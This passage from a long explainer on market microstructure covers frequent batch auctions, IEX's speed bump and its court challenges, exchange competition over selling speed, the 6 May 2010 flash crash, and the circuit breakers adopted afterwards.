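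The realized spread is the part of the effective spread left after losses to adverse selection, to cover the liquidity provider's other costs and profit. It fell under continuous trading, perhaps because firms could get rid of unwanted shares sooner. That would support critics of batching who argued, as Markets Media reported in 2014, that liquidity providers would carry more risk while waiting for the next auction to hedge. The fall offset only part of the increase in adverse selection, so someone who bought shares and later sold them paid about 1.1 basis points more than the previous 22.4.

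The effect depended on how often a share traded. In the busiest third of the sample, adverse selection rose by 39% and trading became more expensive. In the quietest third, it rose by 33%, but other costs fell enough to offset this, so investors paid about the same as before. Only one of four measures of price efficiency improved, so prices did not clearly become more efficient.

In a 2026 study of the same switch, Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang found results more favorable to continuous trading. According to Aldridge's summary, liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, whose shares also earned unusually high returns. Large companies' prices became only marginally more efficient. Faster traders captured more of the gains, while individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

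These results conflict less than they seem to. Indriawan and colleagues studied only the 100 largest companies, and even among these the case for batching weakened as trading became less frequent. Shares with many races plausibly benefit most from a rule against sniping, while shares with few races mainly suffer from the delay. Aldridge similarly concludes from Lee and his co-authors' results that batching slows price discovery most in less liquid shares.

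Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) is harder to reconcile with the Korean comparison. It reports that after the switch, spreads fell and the number of shares on offer more than doubled, rising four- to fivefold in the most liquid shares. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an obvious interest in continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues' data also have a weakness. An auction has no standing best prices, so they had to use the orders left unfilled after each auction. Still, their study has a control group, which makes it the better guide to large companies.

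### European auctions that borrow their prices

Several European exchanges run periodic auctions that last less than a second, alongside continuous order books for the same shares. These auctions grew after European rules capped trading in dark pools, which are venues that hide orders until they trade. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial regulation in the European Union, reviewed the auctions in 2019. According to Aldridge, ESMA found that 99.9% of the orders used a reference price set elsewhere. About 80% traded at the midpoint between the best bid and offer in the continuous market.

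An order of this kind is priced at whatever the midpoint is when the auction clears, rather than at a price the trader sets. If everyone uses such orders, the auction only matches buyers with sellers, and B and C never bid against each other, which is what protected Firm A. ESMA proposed that regulators stop treating auctions that trade only at the midpoint as venues that form prices.

Aldridge takes this as evidence that batch auctions rely on prices discovered in other markets. It is fair evidence about auctions that run beside a continuous market, where traders can copy a price, but much weaker evidence about a market where everyone trades in batches and there is no price to copy. Taiwan's exchange, for example, set its own prices by auction for years.

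Even the European auctions may have reduced sniping. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) studies what happened when restrictions on dark pools moved trading to auctions. The restrictions hurt liquidity and the auctions made up only part of the loss, but adverse selection fell where auctions grew. ESMA documented a shift from continuous trading towards batch auctions and other alternatives between 2022 and 2025, then opened another inquiry in April 2026.

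### How long an interval should be

Defenders of batching can point out that Taiwan's final interval of 5 seconds was 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish suggests. Both intervals are far longer than the microseconds that separate fast traders, so both should stop nearly all sniping, but the average wait would be only 50 milliseconds under Budish's proposal, compared with 2.5 seconds in Taiwan. If so, the rise in adverse selection after 2020 is relevant to his proposal, but the gains from faster trading in smaller companies are much less relevant.

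Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu (2017) model how often auctions should be held when traders use a series of them to adjust their holdings. Traders in frequent auctions have an incentive to buy or sell only a little at a time, which delays trades that would benefit both sides, but rare auctions leave traders with unsuitable holdings after news arrives. If news comes on a schedule, auctions should be as frequent as the news, as Aldridge explains. If it comes at random, auctions should be far more frequent than news, because traders don't know when they will next need to trade.

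Twu and Wang applied the model to Taiwan. The longest interval that could be optimal, in seconds, is

T = 16,200 / ((nα/2 − 1/3) · μ)

where 16,200 is the number of seconds in Taiwan's trading day, n the number of traders, μ the number of news arrivals per day and 1 − α the probability of adverse information, which they set at 5%. With 2,373 traders and 185 arrivals, T is 0.078 seconds. With higher estimates of both, it falls to 0.013. Taiwan's 5-second interval was at least 60 times too long by this standard, whereas Budish's suggestions of 10 and 100 milliseconds are close to the range.

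The calculation is rough because Twu and Wang had to guess the number of traders from the number of trades. A rival model by Daniel Fricke and Austin Gerig, which minimises the gap between traded prices and underlying values, gave an interval of one to three seconds. Twu and Wang preferred about two seconds, partly because they feared that much shorter intervals would start a speed race. That fear looks exaggerated if firms' speeds differ by only 100 microseconds, since at an interval of 78 milliseconds such an advantage would be useful for about 0.13% of news. Neither model accounts for auctions in which nobody trades, which were already the majority at 5-second intervals.

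### A ranking that puts batches last

Aldridge (2026), in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, makes a more fundamental case against batching. She models a continuous exchange with a visible order book, a dark pool and a batch auction as three kinds of queue. A trader's benefit in any of them is

U = s(V − p) − C·w − K

where V is the share's value to the trader, p the price, w the waiting time, C the cost of each unit of waiting and K a fixed cost. The sign s is +1 for buyers and −1 for sellers. One trader's better price is another's worse price, so prices cancel out when she adds up everyone's benefit. What matters is how long people wait and how many beneficial trades never happen.

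By this measure, dark pools rank first, visible continuous exchanges second and batch auctions last. Traders who can see the order book waste time by delaying or hurrying their orders to get a better place in the queue. Dark pools prevent this by hiding the book. A batch auction makes even the most impatient trader wait half an interval on average, at a total cost of E[C] · (T/2) · N for N traders. Some traders may also stay away because rationing could leave them without a trade.

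In her simulation of 20,000 traders, total benefit was 17% higher in the dark pool than on the visible exchange, and 52% higher on the visible exchange than in the auction. The proof requires a moderate flow of traders, limited differences in what they think the share is worth, and a dark pool that reports trades within half a batch interval. In very thin markets, the exchange no longer beats the auction. This result fits poorly with the evidence from Taiwan, where smaller companies gained most from continuous trading.

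The formula also appears to leave out the main benefit of batching. The fixed cost K is the same in every venue, so the formula doesn't penalize a market whose traders spend heavily on cables and towers. Losses to snipers also cancel out, because the sniper gains what the liquidity provider loses. The ranking is therefore a good argument against long waits, but it doesn't show that batching is worse once spending on speed is counted.

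The length of the simulated interval also matters. On average, five traders arrive in each simulated interval, while most 100-millisecond intervals would contain no trades. Aldridge agrees that shorter intervals would reduce the cost of waiting. She also accepts that dark pools depend on visible markets for their prices, so ranking first doesn't justify moving all trading into them.

### Batching in a crash, and why exchanges hesitate

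Longer intervals between auctions might make crashes less severe. *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2022) took orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches. One-second batches gave nearly the same trades and prices as the original market, but one-minute batches made price crashes much less severe. The exercise kept the orders fixed, whereas real traders would send different ones if they knew the market cleared once a minute. A one-minute interval is also hundreds of times longer than one that stops sniping between fast firms.

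Budish sees a smaller benefit for market stability, even when the intervals between auctions are short. Traders have less reason to sacrifice their programs' reliability for speed when a few microseconds don't matter, and exchanges get a fixed amount of time to process a burst of messages. During volatile trading in American government bonds on 15 October 2014, even a state-of-the-art exchange computer fell 65 milliseconds behind.

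He also says that regulators want strong proof before they require batching, but someone has to try it first to provide that proof. Exchanges have little reason to volunteer, because they earn fees on trading volume and sniping adds to it. Indriawan and colleagues think sniping is why volume rose in Taiwan even though investors' costs went up. In 2021 American regulators allowed the exchange company Cboe to hold periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller share markets, and Cboe planned to run them alongside BYX's continuous order book.

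## IEX and the deliberate delay of orders

A speed bump changes less than a batch auction does, because the exchange keeps its continuous order book and only adds a deliberate delay to some or all incoming orders. IEX, which became an American stock exchange in 2016, delays every incoming message by 350 microseconds. Most of the delay comes from a coil of optical fibre that messages pass through before they reach the computer that matches buyers with sellers. The coil was 38 miles long until IEX moved its data centre in 2024, and it is now 44 miles long, according to IEX's *The Speed Bump*.

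### Why an equal delay protects only some orders

The delay applies to cancellations too, so on its own it does not protect Firm A in the earlier example. When news makes A's offer at $10.01 stale, B's order to buy and A's message to cancel both enter the coil. If B's order enters five microseconds before A's message, it also leaves five microseconds before it, and A loses $9 as before.

An order is safer if IEX itself changes the price, because IEX's computers sit behind the coil and price data from other exchanges reach them without passing through it. The simplest case is a pegged order, which the exchange keeps level with a price such as the national best bid, the highest price that buyers are offering on any American exchange. IEX's *Breaking Down M-Peg and D-Peg* (2021) gives the example of a buyer whose pegged order stands at $10.00 when the best bid elsewhere falls to $9.99. IEX needs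 roughly 300 microseconds to learn of such a change and update its orders, according to Darden School of Business' *Innovations for Fairer Markets*. Suppose that a sniper hears of the fall instantly and reaches IEX's entrance at once, which is faster than any real trader could be:

| Microseconds after the fall | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The sniper sells to the buyer at $10.00 | The sniper's order enters the coil |
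| 300 | IEX learns of the fall, too late | IEX moves the buyer's order to $9.99 |
| 350 | | The sniper's order arrives and finds no bid at $10.00 |

IEX has 50 microseconds to spare. But if the buyer had posted an ordinary order at $10.00 and tried to cancel it after five microseconds, the cancellation would have arrived at 355 microseconds, just after the sniper's order.

Snipers can also act before the price has officially changed, and IEX (2017) acknowledged that the delay alone doesn't stop this. A new price usually spreads from one exchange to the next. If four exchanges show a bid at $10.00 and moments later only one does, while the offers to sell haven't moved, the last bid will probably disappear too. IEX uses a published formula, the crumbling quote indicator, to detect such patterns and turn on a warning that lasts two milliseconds or until the price changes.

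IEX's D-Limit (discretionary limit) order uses this warning. It behaves like any other standing offer until the warning comes on, and then IEX makes its price one cent less generous, for example by lowering a bid from $10.00 to $9.99. Because IEX changes the price, the owner doesn't need fast equipment. If the formula is wrong and the market price doesn't move, the owner may miss a good trade.

### Delays for one side only

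An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would take a standing offer but not cancellations. Firm A can then reprice its own offers, and the exchange doesn't have to predict anything. If A needs 150 microseconds to react to news and firm B needs 50, delaying B's order by slightly more than 100 microseconds lets A cancel its old offer before B can take it.

According to Markets Media's *Speed Bumps Questioned*, the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a delay of this kind, which would have held new orders for 350 microseconds if they could trade immediately. Cboe later proposed a much longer delay of four milliseconds for its EDGA share market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, refused Cboe's proposal in February 2020. According to the appeals court judge Walker (2022) in *Citadel Securities LLC v. SEC*, the SEC refused because Cboe had not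 shown that sniping took place on its exchange, and because the delay would have let liquidity providers change their prices by hand at any time of day while other people's orders waited.

The length of the delay matters because investors often buy from several exchanges at once. Information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. With a four-millisecond delay, a liquidity provider on EDGA could have seen an investor's purchases elsewhere and withdrawn its own offer before the investor's order got through. The provider could have avoided trading with ordinary investors as well as snipers, so its displayed offers would have been less dependable than they looked.

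Derivatives exchanges have had more freedom to try this. In 2019 the American futures regulator let ICE Futures U.S. impose a three-millisecond delay on orders that take offers in gold and silver futures, and the German exchange Eurex introduced a similar delay for some share options. In American share trading, unlike futures trading, an exchange generally may not fill an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, so traders can't ignore a venue whose delay they dislike.

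### The case against D-Limit

The SEC approved D-Limit in 2020. Citadel Securities, which also trades at high frequency, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision and lost in July 2022.

The main evidence came from IEX's trading records. The warning was on for an average of 0.007% of the trading day, or about 1.6 seconds, yet 24% of the trading against IEX's displayed offers happened then, more than 3,000 times the share expected if trading had been spread evenly over the day. The London races were similarly concentrated.

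Citadel Securities argued that the figures might show only ordinary bursts of trading. A large investor who buys on every exchange at once could set off the warning with her own orders, and IEX would then move the offers she was trying to take. The SEC replied that such traders can send their IEX order slightly earlier, so that it leaves the coil as their other orders arrive elsewhere. They already make similar allowances for distance. Walker found this reasonable, and also accepted the SEC's distinction between D-Limit and the Cboe proposal. IEX's delay was about an eleventh as long and applied to everyone, and D-Limit repriced orders automatically at a few moments of the day.

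The court had to decide only whether the SEC's reasoning was sound enough to uphold, and it gave the agency great deference on technical questions. The 24% figure is good evidence that fast traders were sniping on IEX, but it doesn't measure how much investors saved once D-Limit was available.

### What happened to costs and volume

Evidence on costs is favourable but limited. In early 2017, IEX was among the American exchanges with the lowest adverse selection in the shares of small and medium-sized companies. For large companies, it did better than most exchanges only when measured by price changes over the first five seconds after each trade. IEX also cites research by Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, who found that after IEX became an exchange, market quality improved in the shares that had traded there most. That comparison covers both IEX's whole design and its new legal status, so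 it can't isolate the effect of the coil.

A delay may also create a cost that spreads don't measure. *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* (Aldrich and Friedman, 2018) models a market with pegged orders and a minimum price step. In this model, a delay can lower the cost of trading but typically raises the cost of queuing. This is plausible because a delay makes standing orders safer, so more people post them. If the price step stops them from offering a slightly better price, they have to wait in line at the same one.

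IEX has grown slowly. The SEC put IEX's share of the equities market at about 3% in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, IEX handled more than 4% of all American share trading and about 8.5% of the trading on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), the company that clears American options trades.

### The options exchange of 2026

In January 2025 IEX asked to open a second exchange, for options. A typical option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, say $60, until a certain date. Its value depends on the share's price, so whenever that price moves, liquidity providers' offers for hundreds or thousands of related options can become stale at once. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares and 1.5 million options. Investors can trade shares away from the exchanges, but not these options.

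IEX Options combines the same 350-microsecond delay with a tool that compares option prices on other exchanges with the price of the share. If the option prices look likely to change, the tool cancels or reprices the stale offers of registered market makers (liquidity providers with a duty to quote continuously) who have chosen to use it. According to its guide for members, IEX also planned connections of equal speed from four data centres, so that firms would gain nothing by moving between them.

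The SEC approved the exchange in September 2025, and Citadel Securities went to court again. It objected that the tool is one-sided because it protects a market maker from a bad trade but leaves the stale offer in place when the price is about to move in the market maker's favour. Citadel Securities called this a rigged game that nobody could avoid, since brokers must send orders to the exchange with the best price. It also argued that the tool would subsidise firms that had declined to invest in faster technology.

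The appeals court rejected all these arguments in May 2026. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Rosenbaum (2026) accepted that the rule treats market makers differently but thought the SEC could reasonably find this fair, because market makers face a special risk and investors would share the benefit through better prices. The tool follows a published formula and acts whether or not anyone is trying to trade. IEX estimated that it would affect offers for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, though up to 0.2% for some options.

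The rule is one-sided, as critics objected, but few ordinary investors would send an order in those moments. The argument about subsidies is weaker. One market maker had reported spending at least $10 million a year just to reduce its losses to snipers, and another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. Both firms had something to gain from the new rule, but their accounts fit the model in which spending on speed is a cost of taking part in the market rather than a service to customers.

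IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026 and planned to add more options in stages until the end of the month. The SEC expects more offers at better prices, but the exchange is too new to compare spreads reliably.

### Why established exchanges keep selling speed

Ten years after IEX opened, most exchange trading still happens without its protections. Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim offer an explanation in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2023). Their model concerns batch auctions, but much of it applies to any rule that makes speed less valuable.

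Exchanges in the model earn money from trading fees and from selling speed, meaning fast connections and data. The same share trades on every exchange and brokers can easily look for the best price, so competition drives trading fees almost to zero. In practice, American exchanges charge each side about a hundredth of a cent per share. But only the New York Stock Exchange can sell a fast connection to its own market, and traders who want to win races there have to pay for it. American stock exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year from selling speed.

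If one exchange switches to batch auctions, it attracts trading and makes a profit, because brokers who search for the best price will find it there. If other exchanges copy it, competition drives trading fees back down, and none of them can sell speed anymore. As a hypothetical example, suppose an established exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed. If it switched, it would earn $300 million in the first year and nothing after that, because its rivals would have copied it. Over five years, it would earn $300 million by switching, compared with $500 million by keeping its current design.

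The exchanges face their own prisoner's dilemma, but they can cooperate where the trading firms could not, because the same few exchanges compete year after year and each can see what the others do. American exchanges must also publish proposed rules for the SEC to review. IEX Options took 21 months from proposal to opening, which gave its rivals plenty of time to prepare a copy.

A newcomer, by contrast, has no income from speed to lose. With the same invented numbers, it gains $300 million even if everyone copies it a year later. This may explain why IEX, rather than one of the large exchanges, introduced the speed bump.

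According to Budish, investors are also unlikely to demand a change, because each loses very little while a few firms have billions of dollars at stake. He thinks a regulator could order exchanges to switch, but that a smaller intervention might be enough if it made switching profitable for the first exchange to do so.

### Whether competition is enough

The court's opinion on IEX Options could support a more optimistic view, that exchanges will offer protection from sniping if investors want it, and that those who prefer an undelayed market can still use one. Rosenbaum points out that other exchanges can compete with a speed bump through their fees and services, and that at least one share market introduced a similar delay after IEX did. The New York Stock Exchange had argued that IEX's delay broke the rules, then proposed a 350-microsecond delay of its own for its smaller market, NYSE American,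 as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reported.

Investors benefit when exchanges copy an innovation, but the expectation of being copied can keep an established exchange from innovating first. Competition therefore depends heavily on newcomers such as IEX, which needed the SEC's approval and victories in two lawsuits to offer what it does now. Three options exchanges that expected to compete with IEX Options supported Citadel Securities in the second lawsuit.

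IEX's modest share of trading doesn't fit either side's argument well. Budish and his co-authors predict that an innovative exchange would win business, and IEX has won some, but not nearly enough to make its rivals stop selling speed. Perhaps a speed bump is less attractive than a batch auction because it leaves ordinary orders exposed, or investors may care little about such a small saving.

### A price that the exchange can see first

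IEX can protect an order only if it receives the relevant price before a fast trader can act on it. That price has to form somewhere else. If every exchange held only pegged orders, each would be waiting for prices to change on another. The same problem limits Europe's midpoint auctions.

The delay must also be longer than the traders' head start. Within New Jersey, 350 microseconds is enough. But if an exchange there followed the price of the future in Chicago through the Spread Networks cable, a sniper using the fastest microwave link would be 2.45 milliseconds ahead, seven times the length of IEX's delay. The exchange would need either a longer delay or a faster link, and getting a faster link would mean joining the speed race.

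AI agents could use a market like IEX to trade shares, or standard goods with prices on several sites, but not to bargain over a flat, because no identical flat has a price elsewhere for the market to follow. If the news that moves a price is a written announcement, the exchange would have to work out the new price itself and delay orders for at least as long as that takes.

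## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Batch auctions and speed bumps are remedies for sniping, which costs investors a little every trading day. The crash in American markets on 6 May 2010 was a rarer and more violent harm. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), no economic news could explain these swings.

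### From 2:32 to 3:08

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash later that year. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its main findings. Prices were already unusually volatile that afternoon, and standing offers were getting scarcer. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. UC Santa Cruz (2016) names the company as Waddell & Reed.

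A program sold the contracts, aiming for 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price and no limit on how quickly it could finish.

At first, long-term investors, high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs bought enough to absorb the selling. The arbitrageurs bought the future in Chicago and sold the SPY fund or the underlying shares in New York's markets, which spread the selling from futures to shares. The high-frequency traders soon held as many contracts as they wanted and began to sell too, often to each other, so the same contracts passed back and forth between them.

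By 2:45:28 the order book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard on the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could still send, change and cancel orders. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every day, and the price began to rise.

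Individual shares took longer to recover. The timeline below adds times from CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, and from FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*:

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts to sell |
| 2:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Futures trading resumes and the price steadies |
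| 2:45:47 | The industrial company 3M reaches its low of $67.98 |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble reaches its low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade for one cent |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its earlier price |

More than two minutes after the futures price had started to recover, Accenture's share price fell to one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had restricted trading in the share, but orders went to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from private investors' orders, including some stop-loss orders that triggered automatic sales when there were almost no bids.

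### How selling led to more selling

A limit of 9% of volume is less cautious than it sounds, because volume includes every trade, and a contract can trade many times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it.

Suppose ordinary trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute. Long-term buyers will take 1,500 of the program's contracts each minute at the current price, and high-frequency traders are willing to hold 4,000 between them. Each contract that the program sells changes hands ten times within the minute. (All of these numbers are invented except the 9% and the 4,000.)

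| Minute | Program sells | Long-term buyers take | Left for high-frequency traders, in total | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 300 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 3,420 | 1,500 | 2,220 | 54,200 |
| 3 | 4,878 | 1,500 | 5,598 | 68,780 |

In the third minute the high-frequency traders reach their limit, and 1,598 contracts have no buyer. The price has to fall until somebody else wants them. If the high-frequency traders also halve their holdings, another 2,000 contracts need buyers, and firms that were buying a minute ago now compete with the program to sell. Meanwhile, the high volume makes the program sell 6,190 contracts in the fourth minute.

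If V is the volume in one minute and k the number of times each of the program's contracts changes hands, volume in the next minute is

20,000 + 0.09 · k · V

When every contract goes straight to a long-term buyer, k is 1 and the program never sells more than 2,000 a minute. If k were 10, its sales would eventually level off at 18,000 a minute. If k were above about 11, volume would keep growing until the program ran out of contracts. A price limit would have broken the loop by stopping the program's sales once the price fell too far.

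CME Group (2010) objected to the joint report blaming this sale. It called the sale a genuine hedge that made up 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of trading during the sale. This defence is weak because it measures the sale against volume, as the program itself did. The timeline would have supported a better one. After the pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in less than six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, and the price still rose, so the sale was dangerous only while buyers were scarce.

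Analysts also disagreed about whether the program pushed the price down at all. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent an order that could trade immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied its trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

### Sixteen accounts

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading behavior, since traders in this market have no official roles. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded regularly and kept its holdings close to zero over the three days before the crash. On average, its end-of-day position could be no more than 5% of its trading volume, and its position during the day could differ from that level by only about 0.5% of volume. They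 classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. About 190 slower intermediaries were active on an average day.

Long-term investors were the accounts whose net purchases or sales came to at least 15% of their trading for the day. As prices fell on 6 May, they sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought. But the 16 high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. A fourth group bought most of the excess futures contracts, and its members were probably selling shares at the same time.

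The researchers then tested whether the intermediaries had changed their behaviour. For each second t, they related the change in a group's holdings, y, to the change in price, p, over that second and the previous 20:

Δy(t) = α + φ · Δy(t−1) + δ · y(t−1) + Σ βᵢ · Δp(t−i) + ε(t)

The coefficient δ was negative for both groups, so they tended to sell when they held a lot. The coefficient β for the current second was negative for the slower intermediaries, who bought as the price fell, like traditional market makers. It was positive for the high-frequency traders, who bought as the price rose and sold as it fell. The high-frequency traders' pattern was almost the same during the crash as on the three days before it, but the slower intermediaries' pattern changed.

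High-frequency traders therefore did not start the crash, but they probably made it worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell sharply. The researchers caution that prices and holdings affect each other, so they can't tell from the equation which caused which. The traders were doing what they did every day, so a regulator watching for unusual behaviour would have had little reason to stop them. The same problem could arise with AI traders.

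### Navinder Sarao's false orders

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with helping to cause the crash by spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. His program placed large offers to sell in several layers. farmdoc daily (2015) gives the example of 5,000 contracts split into four layers of 1,250 at successive prices. As the market moved, the program replaced the layers to keep the lowest offer a few ticks from being filled. Other traders saw the apparent supply and lowered their own prices.

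According to BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, this program ran from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time on 6 May, and its orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. The E-mini fell by 3.6% in that period. The CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016) records that Sarao later admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including 6 May.

His orders help to explain why the market was already weak, but the timing makes it harder to argue that they caused the crash. The CFTC (2015) wrote in its complaint that prices typically rebounded when he turned the program off. On 6 May he cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, and the steepest fall came afterwards, though he kept placing other large orders until 2:45 and cancelled nearly all of them. His manipulation on the other days did not set off a comparable crash.

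FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports that Aldrich and his co-authors thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They thought an unsettled market and the way Waddell & Reed sold were enough to explain it. The CFTC claimed only that Sarao had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, so both views can be right. Sarao's absence from the joint report doesn't settle the matter, because investigators had the complete order book but did not look for spoofing, as their supervisor James Moser said in Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015).

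### Toxic orders and broken arbitrage

Two other accounts offer explanations for why buyers disappeared. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, blame toxic order flow. Orders are toxic for a liquidity provider when their senders know more than the provider does. Their measure, VPIN, compares the imbalance between buying and selling with total volume. If sellers initiate 8,000 of 10,000 trades and buyers 2,000, the difference is 6,000, or 60% of the total. A liquidity provider who sees such a figure has reason to suspect that the sellers are better informed, and to leave the market.

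Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported very high VPIN readings before the crash and suggested that the measure could serve as a warning. *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, by Andersen and Bondarenko, found that VPIN peaked after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly. Easley and his coauthors objected in a 2012 reply with the same title that their critics had tested a method they did not advocate. Even if VPIN doesn't work as a warning, fear of better-informed sellers is a plausible reason for liquidity providers to withdraw. But the largest seller was hedging shares it already owned, so liquidity providers may have feared information that didn't exist.

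Menkveld and Yueshen look instead at the links between markets. Normally, arbitrageurs buy where a large seller is selling and resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in every market. If they stop, the seller has to rely on buyers in its own market. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that seconds before the crash, prices for the same thing began to differ unusually widely between markets, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares that fell hardest. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices diverged between markets first were also the first to crash.

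This account explains the chaos in individual shares better than the others do. It also fits Ananth Madhavan's finding in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012) that the division of trading among many exchanges helped explain extreme price moves. The account doesn't explain why the arbitrageurs stopped. One possible reason is bad data, since Aldrich and his co-authors found that trade reports arrived up to 90 seconds late. An arbitrageur can't safely trade on a gap between two prices if one of them may be a minute old. But price gaps could also be an early symptom of the crash rather than its cause, and Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

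### What an end to sniping would have changed

Kirilenko and colleagues also found signs of sniping, with high-frequency traders buying just before offers became more expensive. From 3 to 5 May, these traders normally accounted for about 34% of purchases that took a standing offer. Their share rose to 58% of the last 100 contracts before a price increase, then fell to 15% of the first 100 at the new price. The pattern was similar on 6 May, so sniping alone can't explain why the market crashed that day and not on the previous three.

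Removing latency rents would not by itself have prevented the crash. The loop in the example depends on volume over a whole minute and on how many contracts traders are willing to hold. A microsecond more or less makes no difference to either. The program sold about 43 contracts a second before the pause, so if the exchange had held a batch auction every 100 milliseconds, each auction would still have needed buyers for roughly four of them. IEX's pegged orders wouldn't have stopped share prices from falling either, because their prices fall with the best bid.

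Liquidity providers who are safe from snipers might post more offers, which would have helped a little. But the model by Budish and his co-authors assumes that holding shares carries no cost or risk, whereas on 6 May the intermediaries became unwilling to hold more contracts. To absorb the long-term investors' excess selling by themselves, they would have needed to hold more than five times their largest holding.

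A duty to keep quoting would not necessarily have helped. The E-mini market had no such duty, but American stock markets had market makers who were obliged to quote, and Accenture shares still traded for a cent.

The five-second pause is a more likely reason that futures stopped falling, since the price began to recover as soon as trading resumed. The pause gave buyers time to send orders, and the auction that followed matched orders at a single price. Jagannathan's finding that one-minute batches soften crashes fits this explanation, although he did not test the events of that day. One recovery after a pause does not prove that the pause caused it, and the pause in Chicago did not stop shares from collapsing on other exchanges. American regulators responded with trading halts for individual shares that applied on every exchange at once.

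## Circuit breakers in New York, in China and on crypto exchanges

The five-second pause in Chicago on 6 May 2010 came from a circuit breaker, a rule that halts or restricts trading when prices move past a set limit. American share markets also had a circuit breaker, but it would have halted trading only if the Dow fell 10% before 2:30 p.m. The Dow fell about 9%, a quarter of an hour after that cutoff, so shares kept trading while Accenture's price fell to one cent. Exchanges have since adopted two new designs, one for the whole market and one for single shares.

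### Stopping the market, or one share

The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day:

| Fall in the index | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | The market closes for the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. They cover every stock and options exchange, so sellers can't take their orders elsewhere, as they did in 2010. These details come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges prepared for the SEC with advice from large trading firms.

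Single shares have moving price bands, under a rule called limit up-limit down. Take a large company whose shares have traded at an average of $25.00 over the past five minutes. The band is 5% on either side:

$25.00 ± (0.05 × $25.00) = $23.75 and $26.25

No trade may take place outside the band. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, before the countdown ends. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and restarts it with an auction.

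The band moves with the five-minute average price once that average has changed by at least 1%. If the average slips to $24.60, the new limits are $23.37 and $25.83. A share can therefore lose a lot over an afternoon without a pause, but it can't fall to a cent in a few seconds. Most shares in smaller companies have a 10% band, and the bands for large companies double in width for the last 25 minutes of the day.

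Shares hit the edge of their bands 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 pauses followed, or about 43 a day, because new orders usually arrive within the 15 seconds before a pause would begin (LULD Operating Committee, *Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). Two SEC economists, Moise and Flaherty (2017), found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that prices tended to return to within the old band after a pause. This suggests that many pauses came from a brief shortage of orders rather than from news. However, the number of cancelled trades, their rough measure of trades at plainly mistaken prices, was no lower than under the simpler halts that the bands replaced.

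### Bands for the night

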